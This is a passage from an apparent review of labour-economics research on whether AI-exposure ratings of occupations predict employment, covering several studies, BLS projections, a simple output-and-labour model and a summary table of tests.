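*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) found another trend that predates ChatGPT. Gan scored all 19,265 O*NET tasks by whether a person produces something, such as a draft report, or judges whether it is right. White-collar occupations with more producing and less judging have grown more slowly in every period studied since 2012, with no break in the trend after 2022. Most of the difference is between families of occupations. Comparing occupations within the same family shrinks the six-year estimate from −0.70 to −0.14. Researchers whose data start in 2022 could mistake this trend for a new effect of AI.

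Occupations with high 2023 exposure scores fell further behind in 2022–25 than in 2019–22. Gan doesn't attribute this to AI, partly because many exposed jobs are also easy to do from home. Gan describes a hiring study by Lambert and Schindler, which found that the apparent effect of AI shrinks sharply after controlling for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found remains after controlling for remote work. The two studies measure different outcomes, and their disagreement is unresolved.

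Researchers can avoid the rating problem by comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, which requires no task ratings. Gan cites a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger in which junior employment at companies that had advertised for people to integrate generative AI fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may have been planning to hire fewer juniors for other reasons.

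### Five measures and one unemployment rate

In *AI and Jobs: The Final Word*, a report for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) ran the same analyses with five exposure measures. Their main measure was the 2021 index by Felten, Raj and Seamans. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth. Exposed workers were also no more likely to leave the labor force or move to less exposed occupations.

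The other measures gave broadly similar results. With the two that use a language model as the rater, unemployment rose slightly more in the most exposed group than among everyone else. The difference was 0.2 percentage points with GPT-4's 2023 ratings and 0.3 with ratings that Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues obtained from GPT-3.5 Turbo. One possible explanation is that the two models put similar jobs in the top group, and that unemployment in those jobs rose for reasons other than AI.

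A difference of 0.2 or 0.3 points is small enough that the choice of comparison group also matters. If hardly anyone in construction or cleaning uses AI, a bad year for builders makes exposed workers look better off relative to the least exposed fifth. Comparing exposed workers with everyone else dilutes that effect but adds moderately exposed people to the comparison group, and neither comparison isolates the effect of AI.

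### Matching official projections

Massenkoff and McCrory report that the BLS projects slower employment growth through 2034 for occupations with higher observed exposure, their measure based on Claude use. The 2023 ratings on their own don't show this link. Because the BLS figures are projections, this comparison doesn't show whether usage data predict actual job losses better than ratings do.

But the official BLS figures are also forecasts, and nobody can check the ones for 2034 yet. The agency's economists study past trends and new technologies, and they may have noticed the same signs of adoption that appear in Claude's logs. If so, agreement would mean only that two groups had interpreted similar evidence in similar ways. A measure that matched the agency's 2008–18 projections perfectly would have missed most of the collapse in programming and telemarketing jobs.

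Yin and Ogut also found that part of the link between exposure and projected growth comes from who uses Claude. In the original measure, a one standard deviation increase in exposure goes with projected growth that is 0.70 percentage points lower. After they adjusted the measure to reflect the whole workforce, the figure was 0.38, about 45 percent smaller.

The researchers then tested versions of the measure on employment from 2015 to 2024, changing only the source of the conversations. With the earliest data from Claude's consumer product, a typical increase in exposure went with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points. With the latest data, the fall was 0.22 points. With data from business use, higher exposure went with a rise in employment.

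### Why employment is a weak test

Even perfect employment data couldn't show directly whether a rating of AI's abilities was right. Employment in an occupation depends on how much labor each unit of output takes and on how much output customers want:

employment = output × labor per unit of output

Suppose AI cuts the labor needed for each insurance claim, lawsuit or website by 30 percent. If output stays the same, employment falls by 30 percent. If lower prices lead customers to buy 20 percent more, employment falls by 16 percent, and if they buy 50 percent more, it rises by 5 percent. The exposure label would be equally correct in all three cases.

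Financial advice may be an example of software doing a task without replacing workers. Automated advisers have existed since the early 2000s, yet the number of human advisers grew by 30 percent between 2008 and 2018. The BLS suggests that cheap automated advice may serve people who would never have paid for a human adviser.

Population growth can also hide automation's effect on employment. When total employment grows by 7 percent over a decade, an occupation can lose a good deal of its work to machines and still add jobs. Firms also give workers new duties when software takes over old ones, and they often shrink by not replacing people who leave, which delays any effect on employment figures.

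The effect of automation on employment and wages also depends on which tasks are automated. In an example from MIT lecture slides (2026), an occupation loses a quarter of its tasks to automation. If those are the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment rises while wages stagnate or fall. If they are the simple tasks, the remaining work needs more expertise, so wages rise while employment stagnates or falls. The occupation's exposure score would be 0.25 in both cases, however finely the raters had graded each task.

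The test can mislead in the other direction too, because jobs disappear for many reasons. The number of surgeons in the BLS data fell by 30 percent between 2008 and 2018, but the decline began before the recent advances in AI, and the agency attributes it to other causes. From 1999 to 2018, about 15 percent of occupations shrank by at least a quarter per decade. Someone who marked 47 percent of occupations as high risk at random would, on average, have included nearly half of those. A rating's correct predictions are therefore weak evidence for it unless it predicts better than a simple alternative, such as the routine-work groups that Coelli and Borland used.

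The table lists the main tests and whether each outcome came after the rating. Where it didn't, a good match shows only that the rating fits past outcomes.

| Method | Tested against | Result | Did the outcome come after the rating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no expert labels, extended by a classifier (Frey and Osborne) | US job growth, 2013–18 (Coelli and Borland) | Explained 2.4% of the variation, and almost nothing beyond routine-work groups | Yes |
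| Automation risk by occupation (OECD) | Job growth in 21 countries after 2012 | 6% in high-risk jobs, 18% in low-risk jobs | Mostly |
| Two vulnerability scores | O*NET automation reports, 1999–2019 (Scholl and Hanson) | About 15%, including pay and employment; 25 plain job features explained about 55% | Mostly not |
| GPT-4's three-level task ratings from 2023 | Payroll records for ages 22–25, to June 2026 (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 19% gap; smaller after controlling for education | Almost entirely |
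| Whether Claude use automates work | The same payroll records | Young workers' jobs fell where use mostly automates | Only in part |
| Task scores averaged over 22 job groups | Unemployment claims, 2015–25 (Frank and colleagues) | Exposed groups worsened from early 2022, then leveled off | Only in part |
| Five exposure measures | US unemployment, 2022–25 (Eckhardt and Goldschlag) | Two showed a rise of 0.2–0.3 points; the others showed no clear difference | Mostly |
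| Share of tasks that produce rather than judge | US job growth since 2012 (Gan) | Slower growth in every period, with no break after 2022 | No |
| Observed exposure from Claude use | Official projections to 2034 (Massenkoff and McCrory) | Slower projected growth; 45% of the link disappears after adjusting for who uses Claude | No outcome yet |
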